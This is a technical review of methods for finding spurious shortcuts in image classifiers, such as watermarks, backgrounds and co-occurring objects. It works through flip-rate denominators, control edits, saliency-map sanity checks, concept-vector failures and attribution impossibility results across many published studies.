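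The type of edit matters too. Blurring still water may hardly change it, whereas blurring fur destroys its texture. Changing a region's colour can show that the colour matters, while a heatmap can show only that the region does. In their simplest experiment, Hinns and Martens gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own background colour, trained a small network on the images, and then changed each background to the colour of the next digit. Their table lists "background" at 100% for every digit. Since the program edited only one segment per image, "background" would make up 100% of the flips even if only one image had flipped. The figure is therefore informative only if it is the share of images whose answer flipped.

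### The denominator in three experiments

In the action-recognition task, the network correctly classified 99.43% of its training images but only 21.41% of the test images, which had different settings. Hinns and Martens blurred every segment that DETR, a standard segmentation model, found in the training images, and counted the flips, where blurring changed the network's answer. Rock accounted for 46.2% of the flips for "climbing", compared with 11.7% for trees and 6.7% for dirt. The flip rate for rock, meaning how often blurring it changed the answer, could be much higher or lower than 46.2%, because the paper gives neither the number of climbing images with rock nor the number of flips.

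The counts for the other actions show how much the total number of flips matters. In one class, the most frequent name was a type of water, with two flips, followed by "teddy bear" and "grass" with one each. In another class, cars caused 49 flips. If the first class had no other flips, water's share would be 50%, higher than rock's share in "climbing", based on only two edits.

For rowing boats, they tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and had the image generator Stable Diffusion replace the water with grass.

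| Segment | Share of flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| river | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| sea | 44.9% | 71.5% |

Dividing the first column by the second shows that there were about 1.28 river segments for every sea segment. River has the larger share of flips only because it was more common. The flip rate for water as a whole was about 70%, which is more useful than either row's rate because the two names describe much the same thing.

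Changing the denominator moved the watermark from last place to first in the horse and zebra task. Combining the two published tables gives approximate presence rates for the other segments. The table below contains limits because Hinns and Martens list only overall flip rates above 1% and flip rates above 15%.

| Segment | Overall flip rate | Flip rate | Implied presence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
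| tree | 5.3% | 16.3% | about 33% |
| grass | 4.6% | 15% or less | about 31% or more |
| horse | 2.9% | 15% or less | about 19% or more |
| watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% | about 5% |
| banner | 1% or less | 23.8% | about 4% or less |

Trees caused more flips than watermarks because they were in about six times as many images. Sorting by flip rate is therefore a better way to find a rare shortcut. But the watermark's flip rate is only 0.7 points higher than that of "banner", and the program repainted watermarks but blurred everything else. If a blurred tree keeps enough detail for the network to use, the tree's flip rate is too low to compare fairly with the watermark's.

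The same problem arises with "horse", a label that DETR often gave to zebras too. Blurring the animal changed the class in only 2.9% of the images. The network may mostly use the surroundings, or a blurred zebra may still be recognisable. Repainting the animals would have helped to decide between these explanations.

Hinns and Martens also trained a network with watermarks in 25% of the images, spread evenly over the four corners. Of the flips that the watermarks caused, 29.6% came from the bottom left, 25.9% from the top left and 22.2% from each corner on the right. Hinns and Martens suggest a slight skew to the left but note that the difference is very small. The percentages match 8, 7, 6 and 6 flips out of 27. If those were the counts, a left-right split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would occur by chance about 70% of the time.

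### Hiding people from a tennis racket detector

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, used edits to search for shortcuts between pairs of objects. Their method, SPIRE, uses outlines that people had already drawn around the objects in COCO photographs, so it does not depend on a segmentation model. The network gives a separate yes or no for each kind of object. For each pair, SPIRE takes the images that contain both objects, covers one object with a grey box while leaving the other uncovered, and counts how often the network's answer about the uncovered object changes.

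Hiding the people changed the answer about tennis rackets in 63% of the images that contained both. Of about 2,700 pairs with at least 25 training images, 29 reached the cut-off of 40% of answers changed, including frisbees and dogs, forks and dining tables, and ties and cats. In a separate task, a network had to tell runways from streets, and hiding the airplanes changed its answer for 50.7% of the runway images.

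The pairs with these flip rates differ greatly in how many images they affect. People appear in 99% of the COCO images with a tennis racket, so the overall flip rate for rackets is about 62%. Sheep appear in about 1% of the images with birds, so hiding the sheep could change at most about 1% of the answers about birds, even though this pair also passed the 40% cut-off.

The search also found pairs that a count of the photographs would miss, so the presence rate is a poor guide to which concepts are worth editing. People are no more common in images with toothbrushes than in COCO as a whole (54% in both), but the network still relied on them to detect toothbrushes. Cats are less common than usual in images with ties, and Plumb and colleagues describe this as a negative pattern, in which a cat's presence counts against a tie.

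Unedited photographs support the tennis racket result. The network detected 86.6% of rackets in images with people and 41.2% in images without them. The two groups of images may differ in other ways, since a racket without a player is more likely to be lying on the floor or hanging in a shop. The edits keep the rest of the scene the same but add a grey box. Because the two tests have different weaknesses, their agreement is much better evidence than either result alone.

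One image also shows how saliency maps can mislead. Its map suggested that the network was ignoring the person, but the network missed the racket after the researchers removed the person, and reported a racket after they removed the racket.

### Removing cars, monitors and keyboards

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, had earlier removed objects by inpainting, which fills the hole with generated background. Their inpainting network struggled with large holes, so they only removed objects that covered less than 30% of the image. In their tests on street and indoor scenes, they never removed sky, road or field. These limits make the edits more convincing but exclude many backgrounds that commonly act as shortcuts.

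They compared scores instead of counting flips. Suppose that an image $I$ contains a keyboard, which is the object $c$. The "keyboard" score $S_c$ should be higher when the keyboard is there and some other object $o$ is missing than when the keyboard itself is missing. The violation rate is the share of images with a keyboard that break this rule for at least one other object:

$$V(c)=\frac{\left|\{I:\ \min_{o\neq c} S_c(I-o) < S_c(I-c)\}\right|}{\left|\{I:\ c\in I\}\right|}$$

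where $I-o$ is the image after the removal of $o$. In one example, the "keyboard" score was 4.67 without the keyboard but only 1.99 without the monitors. The average violation rate over COCO's 80 kinds of object was 34%. For the computer mouse it was over 90%, although the classifier did very well on mice by the usual measure of accuracy. An image with many objects has more chances to break the rule, which makes 34% a strict figure. When Shetty and colleagues used the average score over the other removals in place of the lowest, the rate fell to 24%.

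They also tested a segmentation network. Removing the cars noticeably changed its outline of the road in 21% of images that contained both, and its outline of the sidewalk in 22%. These rates include improvements, and removing an object did help for some pairs. For example, removing an armchair made it easier for the network to outline other chairs and sofas. But unedited photographs suggest that the network outlines sidewalks less accurately when there are no cars. The overlap between the predicted and the correct sidewalk was 0.67 in images with cars and 0.40 in images without them. A segmentation model with such a dependence could also cause errors in CoF tables, by giving a segment the wrong name when the objects that usually appear with it are missing.

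After Shetty and colleagues trained the network on images with objects removed, the two rates fell to 9% for roads and 14% for sidewalks. The network also got better at outlining sidewalks in unedited photographs without cars, where the overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.46, so getting used to inpainted images can't explain all of the improvement.

### Flips that come from the edit

Hinns and Martens call their counterfactuals "always faithful" because, by definition, each one changes the classifier's label. The table, however, attributes that change to a named segment, which is right only if the edit changed nothing else that affects the label. In one of their rowing-boat pictures, Stable Diffusion replaced the water with grass but also altered the faces of the people in the boat and put text on the grass. If the class changes in such a picture, the table adds a flip to "river" or "sea", even if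 the faces or the text caused it. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that such damage is hard to detect automatically. They saw little of it when the segment was small and they gave the generator no prompt, so the watermark results are probably less affected than the boat results.

Even a perfect edit of this kind adds grass as well as removing water. If grass is evidence for another class, the 70% flip rate partly measures the effect of grass. Repeating the test with sand, snow or tarmac would show how much the replacement matters. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), one classifier's accuracy was 91.4% on the original images, 81.3% with the background removed and 72.4% with the background replaced by a texture. Judged by the drop in accuracy, the background appears about twice as important when it is replaced as when it is removed.

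Simple edits can change a classifier's answer no matter which part of the image they cover. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50 soon changed its answers, even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first. It increasingly predicted classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which suggests that it was responding to the pattern of black squares. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its answers had little to do with the picture.

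A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, which allows a cleaner test because the analyst can leave patches out instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues tested a transformer this way, it mostly kept its answers even with large parts of the image missing. Training the ResNet on images with missing patches also helped, but this produces a new network, and the analyst usually wants to know about the original one.

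Plumb and colleagues checked whether their grey boxes had a similar effect. Across all the pairs they tested, covering an object changed the answer 10.0% of the time on average (median 7.7%). They conclude that the boxes alone are unlikely to explain rates above 40%. This is reasonable for most pairs, but the box covering a person is usually larger than one covering a cat or a fork, and it may also hide the arm that holds the racket. A box of the same size elsewhere in the same tennis pictures would have been a better comparison.

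An edit can also fail to change the concept, which makes the measured flip rate too low. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, a single-author preprint, Alavi (2026) used an image generator to change shortcuts such as the background, and a vision-language model to accept or reject the results. Where the true background was known, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed it. If 30% of the edits work and half of those change the class, the analyst would measure a flip rate of about 15% for a concept whose true rate is 50%.

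### Control edits

The most direct control is to make the same kind of edit elsewhere in the image. Shetty and colleagues mirrored the outline of the removed object from left to right and inpainted that region instead, leaving the object in place. The segmentation network's output barely changed, whereas removing the car or sign had changed it a lot. They show this for only a few example images. To count the effect across a dataset, an analyst needs to run the control on every image and subtract its flip rate from the rate for removing the concept. If removing a watermark flips 25 of 100 images and repainting an unrelated patch of the same size flips 8, the watermark accounts for about 17 percentage points. The patch should not cover the horse, or the control will remove evidence that the classifier ought to use.

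Another control is to ask the image editor to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used this control on 500 images and measured how far a model's answer probabilities shifted, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing an object shifted them by 0.096 on average, 0.061 more than the no-change edit did. The no-change edit therefore shifted them by about 0.035, or 36% of the apparent effect of removal. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the share was about 57%, though some of this may come from random variation in the reasoning. As the paper concludes, reconstruction errors alone do not explain the effect of removal, but they are large enough to distort a ranking of concepts.

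The control should also use the same operation as the test. Alavi first compared the edits with simple changes such as mirroring and cropping. In that comparison, 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping a background for another of the same type, appeared to reveal a shortcut. None did when Alavi compared them with placebos of the same kind. Alavi added the second comparison only after the first failed, so it needs a fresh test. The result makes sense, though, because repainting half a picture disturbs a network more than mirroring it does.

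Analysts can also check each edited image before counting it. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a flip counts as verified only if the edit moved its target feature in the intended direction. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires enough change inside the target region and little outside it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) discards an edit if the colours just around the removed object change too much.

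The region outside the segment needs checking even when the edit looks local. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that standard inpainting with diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion, leaves traces of reconstruction across the whole image. Copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the segment can remove most of these traces.

Automatic checks still miss many artefacts in edited images. *EditInspector* (2025) combined two methods for detecting significant artefacts and reached a balanced accuracy of 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 65.7%. A person therefore has to inspect a sample of the edited images, which should include both edits that changed the classifier's answer and edits that didn't.

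### Diffusion edits of seals

*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports flip rates for a network that detects harbour seals in drone photographs from Glacier Bay, Alaska. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to edit the 44 test images in which the network had found a seal with sufficient confidence, and counted a flip when it no longer detected a seal.

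| Edit | Edited images | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals replaced with ice or water | 44 | 36 | 81.8% |
| Seals replaced with boats | 44 | 26 | 59.1% |
| Seals placed in 15 new backgrounds | 660 | 42 | 6.4% |

The 59.1% flip rate for boat edits covers all 44 attempts, both successful and failed, as Aghakishiyeva and colleagues state. Only 20 images had a plausible boat, and the network still detected a seal in half of them. In the other 24, the generator removed the seal but added no boat, and 16 of these must have flipped to give the total of 26. The flip rate was therefore 50% with boats and 67% without them, but someone who saw only the 59.1% would think it described images with boats.

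They take the 81.8% as confirmation that the network relies on the seal's shape, but it is weaker evidence than that, because any working detector should find no seal after someone has removed it. The result does show that the surrounding ice and water were rarely enough for a detection, but not whether the network uses the seal's outline, colour or texture, since removing the seal removed all three.

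The low rate for new backgrounds is better evidence that the network doesn't need its usual surroundings. But three of the backgrounds account for 29 of the 42 flips. Beach scenes flipped 31.8% of the time, rocky ones 18.2% and winter ones 15.9%. The other 12 backgrounds, which include offices and cities, had a combined rate of about 2.5%. A biologist is more likely to photograph seals on a beach than in an office, so the overall rate of 6.4% understates how often the answer flips in the settings that matter.

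### When a flip rate measures the editor

Many recent studies use "flip rate" differently, to mean how often a generator succeeds in changing a classifier's answer. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, built a generator that switches concepts on or off in pictures of faces. They report that it matches or improves on the flip rates of earlier generators. A higher rate is better in their comparison because it reflects the generator's success, so it doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on a particular concept.

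Such a search may also find a false counterfactual. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) separates these from true ones and points out that a barely visible pattern of noise can change a classifier's answer. CoF tables are less prone to this problem because their edits aren't optimised to change the answer.

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), the flip rate for smiling faces fell steadily as the researchers put tighter limits on changes to features unrelated to smiling. The researchers conclude that shortcuts had caused many of the earlier flips. That is plausible, but any restriction gives the generator fewer ways to change the classifier's answer. Testing an equally strict limit on a different set of features would show how much of the fall was due to the shortcuts.

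Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, use such a search to get a class-level result without the flip rate. They measure how much each described feature changes between the original image and the counterfactual, then combine these changes over many images. As with CoF tables, the result depends on which features someone has thought to describe.

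### Cues that stand in for one another

Editing one segment at a time can miss a shortcut if other cues are enough to keep the answer. For example, a classifier might add up eight cues, each worth +1 for "dog" or −1 for "cat", and answer "dog" when the total is positive. If all eight cues in a picture favor "dog", reversing any one lowers the total from 8 to 6 without changing the answer, so every cue has a flip rate of zero. The answer changes only at the fourth reversal, when the total reaches 0.

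Alavi found this in networks trained to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with planted shortcuts, such as a coloured tint, a border and a patch in the corner. With eight shortcuts, a test based on flips found none of them in three of five training runs. A test based on changes in the score found all eight. The score test works because an edit can change the score without changing the answer. In the imaginary classifier above, each reversal lowers the total by 2 whether or not the answer changes. A CoF table could record the average change in score next to each count of flips with almost no extra computation, since the program already runs the classifier on every edited image.

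Score changes can also miss redundancy. If a network responds fully to either a monitor or a keyboard alone, removing one may not change the score. The analyst then has to edit several segments together, as *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) does when it changes combinations of facial features and records a classifier's score. The number of combinations grows quickly. A picture with 12 segments has 66 pairs and 220 sets of three. Joint edits also replace more of the picture, so their controls must cover an equally large area. Hinns and Martens designed their framework to allow searches over several segments, but all their published tables come from editing one segment at a time.

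A test that takes less work is to remove the object and keep everything else. *Corner Cases* (2025) cuts the labelled object out of ImageNet images, fills the hole by inpainting and measures how often the network still gives the original label. Accuracy was higher for classes whose objects tend to be small or off-centre, which suggests that networks rely more on the surroundings for those classes. The inpainting may leave a shadow or part of the outline, so some correct answers could still come from the object. But if a network still labels most pictures "rowing boat" after the boat is removed, the surroundings together contain enough evidence for that label, even when editing the water, the oars and the people one by one never changes it.

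## Whether the underlying explanations find what the classifier uses

Unlike test edits, saliency maps and concept scores only estimate what the classifier uses, and a class-level table built from them inherits their errors. Averaging over many pictures removes some of these errors but not others. Suppose the map's score for the watermark in picture $i$ consists of the true importance $a_i$, an error $b$ that the method makes in every picture, and a random error $e_i$. The average over $n$ pictures is then

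$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i+b+e_i)=\bar a+b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i$$

where $\bar a$ is the average true importance. The last term typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with 400 pictures it is about a twentieth of its size in a single picture. The error $b$ stays the same however many pictures the analyst adds.

Percentages have the same problem. Suppose a classifier relies on the watermark in 20 of the 200 horse pictures that have one. The saliency map marks the watermark in 80% of those 20 pictures, but also in 30% of the other 180, perhaps because the method tends to highlight any text. That makes 16 + 54 = 70 pictures, a salience rate of 35%, although the classifier relies on the watermark in only 10%. With 20,000 such pictures, the rate would still be about 35%, but its smaller margin of error would make it look more trustworthy. To measure these errors, researchers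 need cases in which they already know what the classifier uses.

### Randomised weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. This network reached over 95% accuracy on those images but did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that explains the original network's decisions should change a lot in both tests.

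They applied the first test to Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and both tests to smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradient maps passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient to weight the outputs of a late layer and produces a coarse heatmap. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while passing the gradient back through the network. It failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM, because the maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

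The results for Integrated Gradients were less clear. This method adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, often a black picture, to the real one, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two pictures. After the researchers randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs of the pixel scores, but not when they ignored them. Multiplying by the difference between the pictures explains much of this. With a black baseline, every black pixel around a handwritten digit gets a score of zero, so the digit stands out whatever the network has learned.

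In the Segment Attribution Tables of Hinns and Martens, positive and negative pixel scores within a segment cancel, but random scores cancel less completely in small segments. If pixel scores were random and independent, a watermark of 100 pixels would typically score ten times as high as a meadow of 10,000 pixels. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the real ratio may differ, but the error would still favour small segments.

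Adebayo's team also showed that maps for a one-layer network with a random filter can look like the output of an edge detector, which outlines sharp transitions without using a classifier. The gradient is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at its edges. Since a watermark consists largely of edges, a method that tends to highlight edges could mark it even for a network that doesn't use it.

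Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test with eight methods, and the maps from those that leave the gradient unmodified again changed. The paper also suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so part of the change in a map may be noise.

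These experiments used older network designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to HiT, a vision transformer introduced in the same paper, and HiT's maps changed substantially. This result is reassuring for HiT but weak evidence about standard transformers, whose maps come from other methods.

### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 pictures for every pairing. They controlled what each network needed by training one to name the object and another to name the scene, and then checked what each one used.

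| Test pictures | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. The object network therefore needs the object and the scene network does not, so a faithful method should give the object a much higher score for the object network than for the scene network.

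To compare the methods, Yang and Kim calculated the mean saliency inside the object's outline and averaged it over all correctly classified pictures. The relative mean in a class-level table is calculated the same way, so the benchmark tests this kind of average as well as the individual saliency maps. TCAV, which scores concepts by their direction in a layer's activations, showed the greatest contrast between the two networks, followed closely by GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation gave similar scores for both networks.

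They also trained ten scene networks with a dog in every bamboo forest picture and varied how many other classes also had dogs. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in one to six of the ten classes, but by at most 2 points when dogs appeared in seven or more. The presence rate in the bamboo forest class was 100% for all ten networks, so it could not have revealed this change. TCAV and GradCAM scores followed the change in accuracy most closely, while the other methods' scores changed much less.

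A second measure used only the scene network and compared the object's saliency with that of the patch of scene it covered. The patch should score higher, because the network did slightly better without the objects. GradCAM and plain gradients scored the patch higher more often than the other methods did, while randomly chosen regions would do so about 50% of the time.

For the third measure, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left all the class scores almost unchanged. Most methods other than GradCAM and plain gradients still gave the dog's region much higher saliency in over 80% of the pictures. This result may overstate the methods' error because Yang and Kim kept only positive pixel scores. One part of the dog could raise the class score while another lowered it by the same amount, and a map that highlighted the first part would be correct.

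The ranking of methods depends on the measure. Plain gradients did well on the second and third measures but showed little contrast between networks, so they may be better for ranking concepts within one network than for comparing two. Agreement between methods doesn't prove they are right, because they can share an error. For example, Integrated Gradients and the simpler product of gradient and picture may agree because both preserve the picture's outline.

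Yang and Kim's benchmark is easier than a real tally because each picture has one pasted object, a third to half the size of the scene, whose exact outline is known. SECA's planted text and the series of watermarked zebras test more of the full procedure, but they check only whether the right concept ranks high. None of these experiments compares a salience rate with the actual share of pictures in which the classifier relies on the concept.

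### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Shortcuts are hardest to find when nobody suspects them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They added one of three signals to images in one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the network switched its answer to the signal's class. Networks that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the signal, and those that switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class served as normal networks.

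The researchers then showed pictures with the tag to both kinds of network and compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They scored the visual similarity, calling 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. In each table cell, the first number is for the network that relies on the tag and the second is for the normal one.

| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
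| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

In the dog task, the maps resembled the ideal map almost as much when the network ignored the tag as when it used the tag, and the gradient maps resembled it slightly more. A salience rate based on these maps could be high for both networks. Shared dark areas also raise the similarity score, and the ideal map is dark everywhere except at the tag, so part of each score may be unrelated to the tag. Even so, an analyst should also compute the salience rate for a network known to ignore the concept, because a high rate for the audited network is little evidence that it uses the concept if the other network's rate is just as high.

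To simulate an unsuspected shortcut, the researchers compared the two networks' maps on pictures without the tag. The similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that the maps would not alert a user to the problem. But on their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so the maps did differ. Two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much, so the numbers are hard to interpret without that comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that is comparable across all types of explanation, and according to its subtitle, some explanations may work for unknown shortcuts.

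Counting concepts over many pictures cannot reveal that the classifier uses the tag if all the pictures come from a hospital that doesn't use tags. The blurred background is even harder to detect, because all four saliency methods had trouble with it and a segmentation model would label the region only as "background". When the researchers tested for each feature by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it still had trouble with the blur.

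### Concept vectors that respond to something else

TCAV did well in these two benchmarks, but it can also find a concept significant when that concept is irrelevant to the classifier's task. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in noisy pictures where the bars were red or green. Colour was independent of orientation, and the network classified every test picture correctly. TCAV still found colour significant in two of the network's three layers.

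The network's activations still contained information about the bar's colour, so a linear classifier could find a direction for it. The class score changed slightly along that direction, and TCAV counts only the sign of the change. When Schrouff and colleagues retrained the vectors on resampled pictures, scores for irrelevant concepts tended to be close to either 0 or 1. The same happened with Yang and Kim's pasted objects. Yang and Kim had averaged TCAV scores over the layers that passed a significance test, which may have evened out some of this instability.

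Schrouff and colleagues' alternative, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity, measures how much of the class score comes from the concept. In one version, it subtracts some of the concept from the activations and records the fall in the score:

$$\mathrm{ICS}=h_k(a)-h_k(a-\lambda v_C)$$

Here $a$ stands for the picture's activations, $h_k$ for the score of class $k$, $v_C$ for the concept vector and $\lambda$ for the amount removed. This removal is an edit inside the network. Irrelevant concepts received scores near zero in both benchmarks, but the results depend on the baseline and on having enough pictures to train the vector. Reducing the number of pictures from 30 to 0.1 per dimension of the layer lowered the contrast between relevant and irrelevant concepts from 45% to 15%.

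Even a score that takes size into account will mislead if the vector represents the wrong thing. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this with ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object. For "horse", they trained an ordinary linear classifier, or probe, on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then took 50 pictures without horses that the probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to separate these from other pictures without horses.

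On new pictures, half of which contained the object, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the second kind 74%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so features that merely accompany or resemble the object were enough for about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing. A vector for "car" could therefore partly measure roads, and a high score for "car" might mean that the classifier uses the road. High accuracy does not rule this out, although researchers often take it as a sign of a good concept vector.

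The two vectors for each object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on such accompanying features. The 0.62 probably exaggerates this reliance, because the first probe chose the pictures that trained the second, which would make their vectors similar anyway. Some of the wrongly flagged pictures may also have shown an animal that looks like a horse, which is a different problem from responding to the stable or the field.

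### What attribution scores cannot determine

These failures might seem to be faults that better methods could avoid. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some widely used methods there is a more basic limit. An attribution method gives each feature, such as a pixel, a score for its contribution to the output. The theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for this picture and the average output for a baseline:

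$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output for one class, $x$ the picture, $\Phi_j$ the score of feature $j$, and $\mu$ the baseline, which can be a black picture or the training set. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which adds the features to the baseline one by one in every possible order and averages each feature's effect.

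The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the analyst is asking about, such as black when the question is whether dimming the watermark slightly would matter. It also assumes that the possible classifiers are varied enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do.

Under these assumptions, any rule that uses only the attribution scores to decide between two kinds of behaviour satisfies

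$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

For a rule that decides whether the classifier responds to a feature, sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a response, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly finding none. A coin toss gets 0.5 for both, and the theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

An example with a single feature, the brightness of a watermark, shows how a feature's score can differ from the effect of small changes to it. With black as the baseline, completeness requires the score to equal the output at the current brightness minus the output at black. Suppose the current brightness is 0.8. If a classifier outputs 0 for black and 1 for any brightness from 0.7 to 0.9, the watermark scores 1 although small changes have no effect. If another classifier outputs 0.5 both at black and at 0.8, but its output rises steeply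 around 0.8, the watermark scores 0 although small changes have a large effect.

Class-level claims are usually about removing the watermark altogether. The SHAP score gives the effect of removal exactly when there is a single feature, but may not when there are two. For example, one classifier might output 1 if a picture contains a horse or a watermark, and another only if it contains both. For a picture with both, the feature SHAP adds first raises the first classifier's output by 1, while the feature it adds second does so for the second classifier. Averaged over both orders, each feature scores 0.5 in both classifiers. Yet removing the watermark leaves the first classifier's output at 1 and lowers the second's to 0. Tables built from these scores would look the same even if the flip rate were 0% for one classifier and 100% for the other.

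The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not show that trained networks behave like the ones in the proof. It also doesn't apply to plain gradients, SmoothGrad or GradCAM, because they are not complete. Plain gradients can reliably detect a response to sufficiently small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments with networks trained on three standard image collections. They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted how the output would respond. All five methods, including plain gradients and SmoothGrad, performed close to chance. The experiments did not test averages over a whole watermark, which might be more informative than the score of one pixel.

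Querying the classifier avoids the limit because the analyst measures the behaviour directly. One can try $n$ random values of a feature within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, and conclude that the classifier responds if any of them changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output cannot change faster than a rate $L$, this rule has

$$\text{specificity}=1,\qquad \text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

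If the fraction in the brackets is 0.01, about 230 queries give a sensitivity of 90%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for a watermark of ten pixels. A Counterfactual Frequency table needs far fewer because it tests only one chosen change per segment, but it gives no information about other changes.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. If nearly every horse appears with a watermark, for instance, one classifier may rely on the watermark and an equally accurate one on the horse, so a ranking for one may not hold for the other. The paper's examples include decision-tree ensembles and a form of linear regression, so how much the problem affects tables of visual concepts remains to be tested.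 In any case, an analyst should rebuild the table whenever someone retrains the classifier.

### What readers conclude

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. In an experiment from Adebayo and colleagues' study of unsuspected shortcuts, 200 people rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, and only one group of participants knew this was possible.

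Among people who had not been warned, the median rating for the classifiers with a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores. The explanations made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The warning lowered the median to 2 with TCAV, which gives a score for a named concept, but left it at 3 with SmoothGrad, whose maps people had to interpret themselves.

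Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, found that saliency maps can make readers less accurate. They showed crowd workers pictures that a network had misclassified, with the correct label, and asked which of five other labels the network had given. Some workers also saw five saliency maps from three methods. In the first experiment, average accuracy was 81% without maps and 73% with them. In the second, which used the same 200 pictures for both groups and allowed no worker in both, accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them.

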